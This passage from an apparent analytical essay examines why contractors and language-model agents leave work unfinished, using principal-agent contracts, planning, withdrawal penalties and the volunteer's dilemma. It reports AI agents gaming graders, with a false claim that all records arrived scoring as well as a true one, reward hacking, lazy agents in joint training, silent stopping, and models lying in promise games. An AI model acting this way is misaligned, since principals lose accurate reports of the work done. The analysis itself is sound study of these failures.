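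Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, give the average scores on a five-point scale:

| | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot | 3.82 | 3.48 |

Visitors were more satisfied with the tour when the robot departed from their request, but less satisfied with the robot. The difference in tour satisfaction was statistically significant only among visitors who received critical help first. To rate the robot, visitors reported how satisfied they were with its choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed", and this wording favours a robot that sticks to those habits.

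The experiment did not test sub help, because visitors in both conditions got a full tour. Testing how people react to partial completion would require a robot that leaves out some of what visitors asked for and, ideally, tells only some of them that it has done so.

An earlier pilot with 26 people did not test it either. *Collaborative Autonomy* sets out the robot's selection rule, which allowed only literal help, given to 11 people, and critical help, given to 15. Average satisfaction with the recommendation was 4.36 for literal help and 3.00 for critical help. The two groups also differed in taste, because the robot gave literal help to those whose favourite period already ranked highest for importance in the museum. In a companion paper, *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, Cantucci and Falcone leave the other levels of help to future work.

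### Where language-model agents stop

An agent often stops long after the mistake that caused it to fail. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 failed agent runs in which human annotators marked the root error, the earliest decisive mistake that the agent never repaired. The median run continued for 48 more steps after that error, and 28.4 percent of runs continued for more than 100. In the migration, a contractor might misread the amount of free disk space on Monday and run out on Thursday. Someone who looked only at Thursday's work would blame the disk instead of the misreading. The cause is even harder to trace if the agent invents a result after a tool fails.

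Mittal found a similar pattern in 10,664 runs on synthetic tasks where a program could check every step, so no model had to judge them. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered. Average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last. Mittal takes this to mean that the risk rises as a run goes on, but many runs had already gone wrong by the last third, so earlier errors leading to later ones could produce the same decline. In 21 percent of runs, the agent at least once wrote something that the software could not read as a valid action, which is a lack of skill with the tools rather than with the task itself.

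On more realistic work, a lack of basic skills seems to be a smaller part of the problem. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could generally operate the screen and write code. They failed because they lost track of stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, skipped checks, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

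Guessing does not clearly count as inability, because an agent that lacked a fact could sometimes have got it by asking the benchmark's simulated user. A contractor that does not know the currency of the old prices, but could find out with one message, is able to finish the task and fails to do so. The remedy also differs, because the principal would not need a more knowledgeable contractor if the current one asked.

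Several studies changed what the agent had to work with, which helps show what it lacked. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one turn. Models that did not write out their reasoning managed only a few. Among those that did, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models all date from 2025, but the differences between them show that a stronger model can remove a shortfall that looks like a fixed limit. In Mittal's study, larger open models were also more reliable per step, although the correlation with size was modest (0.36).

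Shortening the agent's context has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns made models less prone to repeat their mistakes. When Mittal gave models a summary of the current state and only the recent messages, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. The history probably contains both mistakes that mislead an agent and working notes it needs, so the effect of cutting it would depend on which are removed.

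More reasoning did not close the gap on OSWorld 2.0, where higher completion came at a steeply rising cost. OSWorld 2.0 concludes that progress depends less on longer budgets or larger models than on keeping track of the task and catching errors early. This may underestimate stronger models. Claude Opus 5, which came out after those tests, scored 75.7 percent on OSWorld-Pro, where tasks have an average of 9.2 sub-goals that each depend on earlier ones. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison cannot show whether the score reflects a better model or easier tasks.

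### Whether to do part or refuse

Suppose the contractor knows on Monday that it cannot convert the last 100 records. It can refuse the job, or explain the problem and offer to move the other 900. With the payoffs used earlier, the offer is worth 80 to a principal that can finish the job itself. If the contractor refuses, the principal can look for someone else. Let r be the probability that another contractor moves all the records by Friday, and suppose the principal gets 0 otherwise. Refusal is then worth 100r, so the offer is better if r is below 80 percent.

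But if the principal cannot read the old format either, the 900 records are not enough for the switch-off, and the partial work is worth nothing by Friday. If the transfer also deletes each record from the old database as it goes, stopping at 900 leaves the firm with two incomplete databases, which is worse than if the contractor had refused the task.

The contractor often cannot tell which of these situations it is in, because it does not know what the principal can do or who else is available. An open offer of 900 lets the principal decline, or accept and hire a specialist for the rest. Silently accepting the whole job removes those options and risks losing 200, which is one argument for a duty to give notice.

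More often, the contractor is unsure whether it can finish. Let q be its chance of moving all 1,000, and suppose it would discover any problem too late for anyone to fix it before Friday. If it always reports the problem, accepting is worth 100q and refusing is worth 100r, so it should accept only if it is more likely to succeed than whoever the principal would find instead. For a job with 50 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, q is about 60 percent. A contractor that thinks of itself as 99 percent reliable will accept this job even when the principal could easily have found someone with an 80 percent chance of finishing it.

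## Inconvenience: finishing costs the contractor more than it gains

Some contractors can finish the job but choose not to. Suppose the last 100 records are in an old format that the contractor can read but has to convert by hand, one at a time. It reaches them on Wednesday, with enough time to convert them before Friday.

### When it pays to stop

Suppose the payment for the migration is 50, on the same scale as the principal's payoffs, and converting the last 100 records takes effort equivalent to a loss of 30 for the contractor. If records are missing, the principal finds out with probability d and withholds the whole payment. The contractor cannot recover the effort it spent on the first 900, so its decision whether to finish depends only on the remaining effort and the expected payment.

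| What the contractor does | What it can expect from Wednesday on |
|---|---|
| Converts the last 100 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Stops and says nothing | 50(1 − d) |
| Stops and tells the principal | 0 |

Finishing is at least as good as silence if

20 ≥ 50(1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.6

The threshold for d is the cost of the remaining work divided by the payment. If d is only 0.5, a contractor who stops and says nothing can expect to earn 25, so a self-interested one stops. If the remaining work cost 60, finishing would lose money even if the principal were certain to check.

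This rule doesn't include the principal's possible loss of 200, so a contractor with these incentives makes the same choice whether the missing records are worthless or could ruin the firm. The contract also discourages disclosure, because the contractor earns nothing by admitting the gap but 50 by staying silent if the principal doesn't notice. If the principal instead pays 5 for every batch that arrives, the contractor can report nine batches and collect 45. That is more than the 20 it would get by finishing under the original contract, but the tenth batch would bring in only 5 more for 30 of effort.

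The threshold falls if the contractor has more at stake than one payment. If getting caught also loses it future business worth 100, it should finish whenever d is at least 30/150, or 0.2. Mistaken inspections raise the threshold. If only the payment is at stake and the principal wrongly withholds it for one finished job in ten, d must be at least 0.7, because finishing no longer guarantees the 50.

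The probability d can also differ from p, the chance that the principal notices the gap before Friday. If payment is due a month later, customer complaints may reveal the missing records in time for the principal to withhold payment but too late to save the records. A late payment date can therefore deter a contractor from stopping, but it doesn't protect the principal if the contractor stops anyway.

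### Contracts when nobody watches the work

Economists call this a principal-agent problem: one party pays another for work whose effort it cannot observe. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, adapted the economists' solutions to robots and software agents. Her "manager" is the principal. The basic analysis makes these assumptions:

- The two agents have no common goal, and neither is benevolent.
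- The contractor chooses an effort level, meaning how long and how intensively it works. It prefers less effort and more reward.
- The manager cannot watch the effort, or would find it too costly, perhaps because it is busy with another task.
- Both agents can see the outcome, which has a value in money.
- A contractor that declines the job gets a known amount of utility from doing something else, called its reservation price.

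If the outcome depends only on effort, the manager can offer a "forcing contract", which pays for the required outcome and nothing otherwise. In Kraus's example, a cleaning robot can collect rubbish for another company with low, medium or high effort (e = 1, 2 or 3). The robot's utility is 17 − 10/r − 2e, where r is the reward, and it accepts only contracts that give it a utility of at least 10, its reservation price. The smallest reward it would accept is therefore 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium and 10 for high. The manager does best by asking for medium effort, because high effort would triple the reward.

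Often the outcome also depends on luck. A robot that works hard in a clean street may collect no more than a lazy one in a dirty street. The manager then sets a reward rᵢ for each possible outcome qᵢ. To get effort level ê, the rewards must satisfy two conditions, where P(e, qᵢ) is the probability of outcome qᵢ at effort e, U is the contractor's utility and û is its reservation price:

Σ P(ê, qᵢ) U(ê, rᵢ) ≥ û

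Σ P(ê, qᵢ) U(ê, rᵢ) ≥ Σ P(e, qᵢ) U(e, rᵢ) for every other effort level e

The first constraint makes the job worth accepting, and the second makes ê the contractor's best choice once it has accepted. The manager maximises its own expected utility subject to both constraints.

Kraus's main result for this case concerns agents that are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount they receive. The best contract is then usually

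rᵢ = qᵢ − C

The manager keeps a fixed amount C and the contractor, a robot, takes the rest. Suppose the outcome is worth 8 or 10. Low effort costs the robot 1 and gives a one-in-four chance of the better outcome, while high effort costs 2 and gives a seven-in-eight chance. If the robot's reservation price is 1, the manager sets C at 6¾, so the robot receives 1¼ or 3¼. After subtracting the cost of effort, the robot averages 1 with high effort and 0.75 with low effort, so it works hard without supervision.

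This contract would also change the contractor's choice in the migration. A contractor that bears the whole outcome can expect 70 − C if it converts the last batch itself, and 80 − C if it discloses the shortfall to the principal, which can finish the job at a cost of 20. Disclosure becomes the best option, whereas it was worthless when the principal withheld payment for any shortfall.

However, a contractor who accepted these terms would have to cover a loss of 200 if things went wrong, and many could not. A risk-averse contractor would also want compensation for taking the risk. Kraus describes a procedure for that case, in which the manager finds the cheapest set of rewards that would induce each effort level, then chooses the most profitable level for itself.

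Kraus also reports that imperfect monitoring of effort benefits neither side if the contractor is risk neutral, though it can help if the contractor is risk averse. Inspection can still be useful in the migration, because this result assumes that both parties see the outcome, and here the principal may not notice the gap. A forcing contract effectively assumes that d is 1.

If the two agents work together repeatedly, the manager can judge the contractor by its results over many tasks. *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments* (Kraus, 1993) describes a manager that adds up the outcomes so far and compares them with what the agreed effort should have produced. If the shortfall exceeds a set limit, the manager imposes a large punishment. With a well-chosen limit, it will rarely punish a contractor that keeps to the agreement, and will eventually punish one that doesn't. A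 principal with only one database to migrate cannot use this method.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Even a principal that inspects every job may check only some of what it needs done. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

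One version of the model concerns a homeowner and a builder. The builder divides its time and effort between t₁, spent on things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂, spent on finishing on time. Its pay is αx + β, where x is a measure of timeliness, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. Its personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and it will work up to a certain total without a bonus. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if t₁ is 0.

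If there is a bonus for timeliness (α > 0), the builder earns more from an hour on t₂ than from an hour on t₁ for the same effort. It therefore puts all its time into t₂, and the job becomes worthless. If α is negative, it neglects timeliness instead. If α is 0, it doesn't care how it divides its hours and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that, among pay schemes of this form, a fixed wage is best even if the builder is risk neutral.

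Suppose the principal pays for the migration by the number of records in the new database, which it can count perfectly. The contractor could create all 1,000 records but leave the payment history blank in the 100 that are awkward to convert. The count would be correct even though the job was incomplete. Checking the count more carefully would not prevent this, and paying more per record would make it more tempting.

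The argument holds only if the unmeasured part of the job is essential. That is true of the switch-off, but not of a job like the customer newsletter, where a bonus for quantity may be worth some loss of quality. A fixed wage also gets only as much work as the contractor is willing to do without a bonus. If converting the last 100 records takes more work than that, the contractor will leave them unconverted.

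Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for this kind of reasoning in fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, typically keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. An owner has reason to protect the long-term value of the business, but a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, but franchisees and managers differ in other ways that could also explain it.

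### Leaving out goals that are not worth their cost

An agent may also leave something out in good faith. *Classical* planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions, requires a plan to reach every goal. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* considers agents that do not have enough resources for all their goals and have to choose a subset. In the version called "net benefit", each goal has a utility and each action a cost, and the planner maximises

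utility of the goals achieved − cost of the actions taken

Suppose each of the ten batches is worth 10. Nine of them cost 4 each to move, and the tenth costs 30.

| Batches moved | Net benefit if each batch is worth 10 | Net benefit if only all ten together are worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Nine | 90 − 36 = 54 | 0 − 36 = −36 |
| All ten | 100 − 66 = 34 | 100 − 66 = 34 |

The planner leaves out the expensive batch under the first set of values but moves all ten batches under the second, which describes the switch-off. If the tenth batch cost 70, the best plan under the second set would be to do nothing, which this kind of planning allows. A planner given values that match what the principal wanted would therefore never stop at 900.

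The contractor also cannot always judge goals one at a time, because some goals share costs. Suppose a conversion program would cost 15 to write and 4 to run on each old-format batch, and each batch is worth 10. Converting one batch would cost 19 and bring in 10, but converting three would cost 27 and bring in 30. A contractor that judges each batch separately could reject all three and miss the net gain of 3.

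### Paying to withdraw

The planner chooses before it starts, but a contractor may discover the awkward format only after it has agreed to do everything. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that look profitable at signing and become unprofitable later. It proposes setting a penalty for each party in advance and letting either party leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. These penalties are meant to make leaving possible, whereas ordinary penalty clauses, such as those for missed deadlines, usually exist to make people keep a contract.

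The parties could instead list the events that would change their obligations, as in "if more than 50 records use the old format, the fee rises by 20". But they may not foresee every event, and there can be too many combinations to manage. Sometimes only one party can see what happened and has a reason to lie about it. With a withdrawal penalty, the contractor doesn't have to prove anything about the format.

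The principal can adapt this idea to the migration by letting the contractor report nine batches on Wednesday and accept its payment of 50 minus a deduction k. Converting the last batch costs the contractor 30, but the principal can finish the job for 20.

- The contractor prefers to withdraw if 50 − k is greater than 20, so if k is below 30.
- The principal pays 50 − k for something worth 80 to it, leaving 30 + k. This is better than the 50 it would keep from a completed job if k is above 20.

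At a deduction of 25, the contractor gets 25 instead of 20 and the principal gets 55 instead of 50. If converting the records costs only 10, the contractor finishes, because it then keeps 40. The option also makes honesty more attractive. The contractor now does better by staying silent only if the chance of detection, d, is below 0.5, rather than 0.6.

This goes beyond Sandholm and Lesser's model, where withdrawal cancels the whole deal and the main reason to withdraw is a better offer from someone else. They show that withdrawal penalties can raise both parties' expected payoffs and allow deals that neither would accept if the contract were fully binding.

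The benefit remains even when the parties act strategically, which the penalties encourage them to do. A party that wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other will leave first and pay the penalty. If both wait, they may remain in a contract that both would be better off without. In the migration, waiting until Thursday evening would also leave the principal less time to convert the records. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* compared several ways to set the penalties and found that low penalties above zero worked best in every setting tested.

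### What takes the place of cost in a trained model

A language-model agent receives no wage, so the stopping rule needs a different interpretation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If stopping at 900 records scores better on average than finishing, training will tend to make stopping more common. This can happen without the model weighing the downsides of continuing or wanting to avoid work.

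If the reward deducts something for every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, finishing can score lower than stopping early. Suppose an accepted migration scores 1, the last batch takes 4,000 tokens, and the grader deducts 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. Ignoring the tokens already used, finishing scores 0.6 and stopping scores 1 − d on average, where d is now the probability that the grader rejects an incomplete migration. Finishing scores higher only if d is above 0.4.

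A fixed limit on tokens or steps can make finishing impossible, not just inconvenient. An agent with 20 steps left can't complete a batch that needs 50, just as it couldn't if the disk were full. But if one allowance covers several jobs and enough steps remain, finishing is possible but inconvenient, because spending 50 steps on the last batch leaves fewer for the next job.

Rewarding work that looks finished reduces d. If the grader reads only the agent's final message, a false claim that all 1,000 records have arrived can score as well as a true one. With no deduction for length, finishing and stopping early then both score 1, so training favors neither. Even a small deduction for length makes stopping early score higher.

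### "Lazy" agents in joint training

Researchers sometimes train several language-model agents together and give them one reward for the final result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under this arrangement as an open problem, because an agent that says almost nothing gets the same credit as the others. Unlike people splitting a fee, each agent receives the full reward, so an agent still gains from working if its work makes the difference between success and failure. It gets the same reward for staying silent only when the group would have reached the same result anyway.

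One proposal is to reward each agent partly for its own contribution. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this with a method based on Shapley values, which average what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the group. Suppose a planner alone solves 70 percent of problems, a second agent alone solves 40 percent, and together they solve 80 percent. The planner adds 70 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, for an average of 55. The second agent adds 40 or 10, for an average of 25. Equal credit would give each agent 40. According to the survey, even approximate Shapley values may not remain practical in groups of 100 or more agents.

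*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to a pair of agents trained together. It used ReMA, a method in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors while a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. The two take turns on maths problems, and training spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over all the turns.

In one case, the pair had to count the ways of arranging the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent's first turn was blank. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260.

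Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0 percent and the trained pair 74.4, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. Instructions against blank or trivial answers raised the trained pair's score to 75.6 and increased the reasoning agent's influence, though not to its level before training. The table gives a broader measure, the average over seven sets of maths problems. Its last column shows results for Dr. MAMR, a revised training method that Zhang and colleagues designed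 to prevent lazy behaviour.

| Model | Untrained pair (%) | ReMA pair (%) | Single trained agent (%) | Dr. MAMR pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

Joint training made the pair better on average, but still worse than a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to laziness, though dividing a problem between two agents may also hurt performance in other ways. The models were also small by current standards, and maths problems are very different from long office jobs.

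The training formula seems to explain part of this, because it divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If the pair can reach the same correct answer in two turns or four, and the turns are otherwise equal, training reinforces each turn of the shorter conversation twice as strongly. This would favour conversations with blank or copied replies, which were shorter on average during the first 20 training steps. Another possibility is that easy problems need both fewer turns and less help from the second agent.

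Zhang and colleagues say that the same bias protects short conversations that end in a wrong answer. But their formula divides by a smaller number when a conversation is shorter, which makes penalties larger as well as rewards. The bias should therefore favor fewer turns only when the conversation succeeds.

Dr. MAMR removes this division, rewards steps that influence what follows, and trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when necessary. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 42.6 percent with ReMA and 52.3 percent with Dr. MAMR. When Zhang and colleagues restored the division but kept the other changes, the pair still scored 47.9 percent, so the division accounts for only part of the difference. These comparisons measure accuracy rather than influence, so they do not show how much each change reduced lazy behaviour.

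A more detailed reward can make things worse. When Zhang and colleagues added a score for every turn from a separate model that judges mathematical reasoning, training collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the work the scores should measure.

The experiment does not show that the "lazy" agent saves itself effort at another's expense, as the word suggests. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and they share the reward, so neither has a separate interest. Low influence can also mean that a step was redundant. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner had calculated an answer before the reasoning agent's first turn. The instructions that reduced the imbalance also told the planner not to concentrate on calculating the final answer, so the reasoning agent may have contributed more partly because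 the planner left it more to do.

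## The belief that the principal can finish the work

A contractor may leave the last 100 records unconverted because it thinks the principal still has the program that wrote the old format and can convert them more easily. If it learned that the principal had deleted the program, it would convert the records itself, whereas a contractor that stopped to save itself work would still leave them.

### Can finish, will finish, and knows there is something to finish

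The thought "the principal will take care of it" combines three beliefs. Any of them can be false.

| What the contractor believes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The principal can convert the last 100 records. | The principal deleted the old program last year. |
| The principal will convert them. | The principal has the program but is spending the week on invoices. |
| The principal knows that 100 records are missing. | The contractor never said so, and the principal assumes that all 1,000 arrived. |

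Whether the principal can finish the work depends on the context and the time. A principal that can convert the records at its desk on Wednesday may be unable to do it from an airport on Friday. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, write Pow(Ag, τ, c, t) for "agent Ag has the power to achieve task τ in context c at time t". They also argue that an agent cannot use a power it does not know it has. Similarly, a principal that knows it can convert old records won't do so if it doesn't know that any need converting.

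*Delegation and mental states*, a set of slides from research institutes in Italy and France, helps to explain why a belief about the principal can stop the contractor from working. In the logic that *Delegation and mental states* presents, agent i intends a result φ only if i has φ as a goal and believes that φ will not come about without i's intervention. It follows that

Belᵢ Indep(Fφ, i) ∧ Intᵢ φ → ⊥

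Fφ means that φ will be true at some point, and Indep(Fφ, i) means that if this happens, the other agents will bring it about without i. ⊥ denotes a contradiction. So a contractor that becomes convinced that the principal will convert the records can still want them converted, but it can no longer intend to do the work itself. If it believes only that the principal can convert them, it can keep that intention. The contractor drops the intention when its belief changes from "can" to "will", often on little evidence.

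### Whether the principal could have done the task itself

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two reasons for delegating. In weak dependence, the principal could do the task but prefers to give it to someone else, while in strong dependence it can't do the task because it lacks the expertise, physical skill, reaction speed or up-to-date local knowledge. They expect software agents to be useful mainly in strong dependence. If they are right, a contractor that assumes the principal can finish the work will tend to be wrong in the cases where agents are most useful.

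A principal can also depend weakly on the contractor for one part of a task and strongly for another. Anyone in the firm could run a script that copies the first 900 records, but the last 100 require someone who understands the old format. The contractor may have watched the principal copy ordinary records many times and still not know whether it can copy these. The work left at the end of a job is often the hard part, so the principal's past success with the easy part is poor evidence that it can finish.

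The contractor acts on its beliefs about the principal's dependence, and those beliefs may be wrong. As a first approximation, Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that each agent is right about its own abilities and resources but may be wrong about those of others. This doesn't always hold, since agents also overrate themselves. But the principal probably does know whether it deleted the old program, so the contractor can find out by asking.

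### How the belief conflicts with the contract

Under the contract, both parties believe that the principal has the goal of not doing the task itself. A contractor that leaves the last batch for the principal is therefore counting on the principal to do work that both understand it does not plan to do.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of a contract, however, the principal's goal depends on its belief that the contractor will achieve the task in time. If the contractor reports on Wednesday that 100 records remain, the principal loses that belief, and with it the reason to stay out of the work. If the contractor says nothing, the principal keeps the belief and continues to leave the records alone. A contractor that expects the principal to step in but stays silent therefore makes that less likely.

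The contractor might hope that the principal will count the records, while the principal may assume that the contractor already has, so neither counts them.

Sometimes the expectation is reasonable. If the principal converted the awkward records itself after each of the last five migrations, the contractor has good evidence that it will do so again. But the parties may then have understood the task as moving only the records that the script can read, in which case the contractor has completed it.

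### When handing the work back is better for both

A well-meaning contractor will want to know which option is best for the two parties together. Their joint benefit is what the principal gains minus what the contractor spends on the remaining work. The fee cancels out because one party pays what the other receives. With the payoffs used earlier and the contractor's cost of 30 for the last batch, the options are as follows.

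| What the contractor does on Wednesday | Joint benefit |
|---|---|
| Converts the last 100 records | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Tells the principal, which converts them for 20 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Leaves them and says nothing | 280q − 200 |

The last formula is the earlier one for undisclosed work, with q as the probability that the principal finds the gap and finishes the job anyway. Silence is better than finishing only if

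280q − 200 > 70, which means q > 270/280 ≈ 0.96

The principal will finish the job only if it notices the gap, is able to convert the records, and then does so. Suppose the contractor is 98 percent sure of the first condition, and 98 percent sure of each later one if those before it hold. Multiplying these gives a probability, q, of only about 94 percent that the principal will finish the job, so the contractor should finish it itself.

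Even if q is 1, silence is only as good as telling the principal. It can be better only if the message itself causes some loss. If reading it causes the principal a loss of 1, silence is better when q exceeds 279/280, or about 99.6 percent. This might happen if the principal has a reliable automatic count and has asked not to be disturbed.

Even if the contractor hands the work back openly, the principal may be unable to finish it, but a principal that knows about the gap will keep the old database on, so the result is 0 instead of −200. If s is the probability that the principal finishes after hearing about the gap, handing back yields an expected 80s, which is better than the 70 from the contractor finishing the job if s is above 87.5 percent. The contractor can do better by asking on Wednesday whether the principal can finish, and finishing the job itself if the principal says no. If the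 answer is reliable and arrives in time, the expected joint benefit is 80s + 70(1 − s), which is never below 70.

If the fee stays the same, the contractor saves 30 and the principal spends 20, so the contractor gets more than the whole net gain of 10. A deduction from the fee, like the one considered earlier for withdrawal, can leave both better off if it is between 20 and 30.

All of this assumes that the principal can do the rest for less than 30, including working out what the contractor has already done. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured this kind of extra work by interrupting a coding agent and giving its half-finished repair to a second agent. Some second agents received only the code, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes on its work. Compared with the code alone, notes reduced the median number of actions and tool responses by 20 to 46 percent,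 depending on the model and the type of notes, and full logs reduced it by 57 to 59 percent.

A saving of that size could determine whether handing the work back is worthwhile. If good notes reduce the principal's cost by 40 percent, to 20, then without notes the cost would be about 33 and the joint benefit about 67, slightly less than if the contractor had finished.

Notes did less to help the second agent succeed. At the 110 stopping points where the repair was still incomplete, agents that saw only the code completed 13.6 to 23.6 percent of repairs, depending on the model. The best type of log or notes for each model raised this to 23.6 to 28.2 percent. A contractor therefore can't assume that the last part will be easy for whoever takes over. However, these were fairly small models working on difficult repairs, so the low rates don't show that a principal would usually fail to finish.

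The wording of a notice matters too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviews a request with all the facts available and identifies an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A model then writes a handoff note, and a separate model call chooses an action based on the note, without seeing the full record. Under the baseline policy, an explicit obstacle calls for a safe fallback, but a caveat does not block the action. In the migration, "100 records are missing, so keep the old database on" is an obstacle. "Some older records may need attention" is a caveat, and a principal that reads it could still switch off the old database on Friday.

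### Several agents, each expecting another to finish

If the principal hires several contractors and any one of them could convert the last batch, each can expect another to do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the principal's position OR-dependence, because only one of the agents needs to act.

Game theorists describe the contractors' problem as a volunteer's dilemma. Each of N players receives a benefit B if at least one of them volunteers, and 0 if nobody does. Volunteering reduces a player's payoff by c, which is less than B. A player that knew what the others would do would therefore volunteer only if none of them would. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that in a three-player version, if players do not randomise, the equilibria have exactly one volunteer.

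The rules do not determine who that volunteer is. If the players are alike and cannot coordinate, the natural equilibrium is one in which each volunteers with the same probability v. A player is willing to randomise only if both choices have the same expected payoff:

B − c = B(1 − (1 − v)^(N − 1))

The left side is the payoff from volunteering. The right side is B times the probability that at least one of the other players volunteers. Solving for v gives

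v = 1 − (c/B)^(1/(N − 1))

and the probability that nobody volunteers is

(1 − v)^N = (c/B)^(N/(N − 1))

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in language-model agents, includes this game with five players, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3. The table applies the formulas to one round of that game and to smaller and larger groups with the same payoffs.

| Players | Each volunteers (%) | Nobody volunteers (%) |
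|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 33.6 |

With five players, exactly one volunteers about 41 percent of the time, and two or more do the same work about 30 percent of the time. The average payoff is 5 per player, or 25 in total. If the five had agreed in advance on one volunteer, the total would have been 5 × 8 − 3 = 37. In M3-BENCH itself, the agents play ten rounds, which gives them a chance to settle into roles.

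*Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same payoffs to passers-by who could rescue an injured person. It suggests that people are less likely to help in larger groups because they believe that others will. A weaker belief is enough in the equilibrium. Each of the five players correctly expects somebody else to volunteer about 62 percent of the time, which makes each player indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering. The group can therefore leave the job undone even when every player's expectations are correct.

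Adding players can help. In the standard game, one volunteer guarantees success. But *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) points out that if effort only makes success more likely, a larger group can have either a higher or a lower chance of succeeding. Ten contractors trying to decode an obscure format might do better than two, even if each tries less hard.

Announcements could help the players coordinate if they are honest. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine language models in games where agents made public promises. In the volunteer's dilemma, agents lied 35 to 41 percent of the time in groups of three to ten, with no trend by group size. Some of these lies could have helped the group, as when an agent says it will not volunteer and then does. But a contractor that leaves the last batch because another promised to convert it takes a considerable risk if the other behaves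 like these models.

Making one agent solely responsible avoids the problem of choosing a volunteer. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a related result about group decisions. Two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them makes the decision alone, and a larger group can avoid it only by electing one member to do so.

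### Plans that nobody knows in full

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that every player can see the unfinished work. In a distributed plan, perhaps no player can, because nobody knows the whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that each part of such a plan is known to at least one agent, but this does not ensure that the parts add up to the whole.

Suppose the principal divides the customers among 26 contractors by the first letter of their names. Each contractor moves all the records it has and truthfully reports that it has finished. But 100 customers are firms whose names begin with a number, so they are on nobody's list. No contractor is waiting for another to move them, because no contractor knows they exist. If asked, each might reasonably say that another contractor must have them. Someone has to compare the combined lists with the old database to find the gap.

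### What language-model agents do

An agent that hands work back can look much like one that has finished. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes how a model usually works in a loop, using tools, until it judges the task complete and notifies the user. The loop can end the same way when the model leaves the last part for the user to write, so the user depends on the final message to know whether the work is finished.

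A coding agent can also leave a placeholder, such as an empty function with the comment "convert old records here". The placeholder shows the gap only to someone who opens the file, and even that person can't tell from it why the agent stopped. The agent may have expected the user to fill in the function, been unable to write it, or run short of steps.

Agents that are waiting for one another are similarly hard to recognise. In the software for running teams that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built in *Aligning AI Teams*, an idle agent wakes when it receives a task or a message, and a run can end when every agent's queue is empty. If every agent were waiting for another to write first, the queues would all be empty and the run would end just as it does when the work is complete.

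Srinivasan and colleagues used this software to compare single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, and could not fully achieve both.

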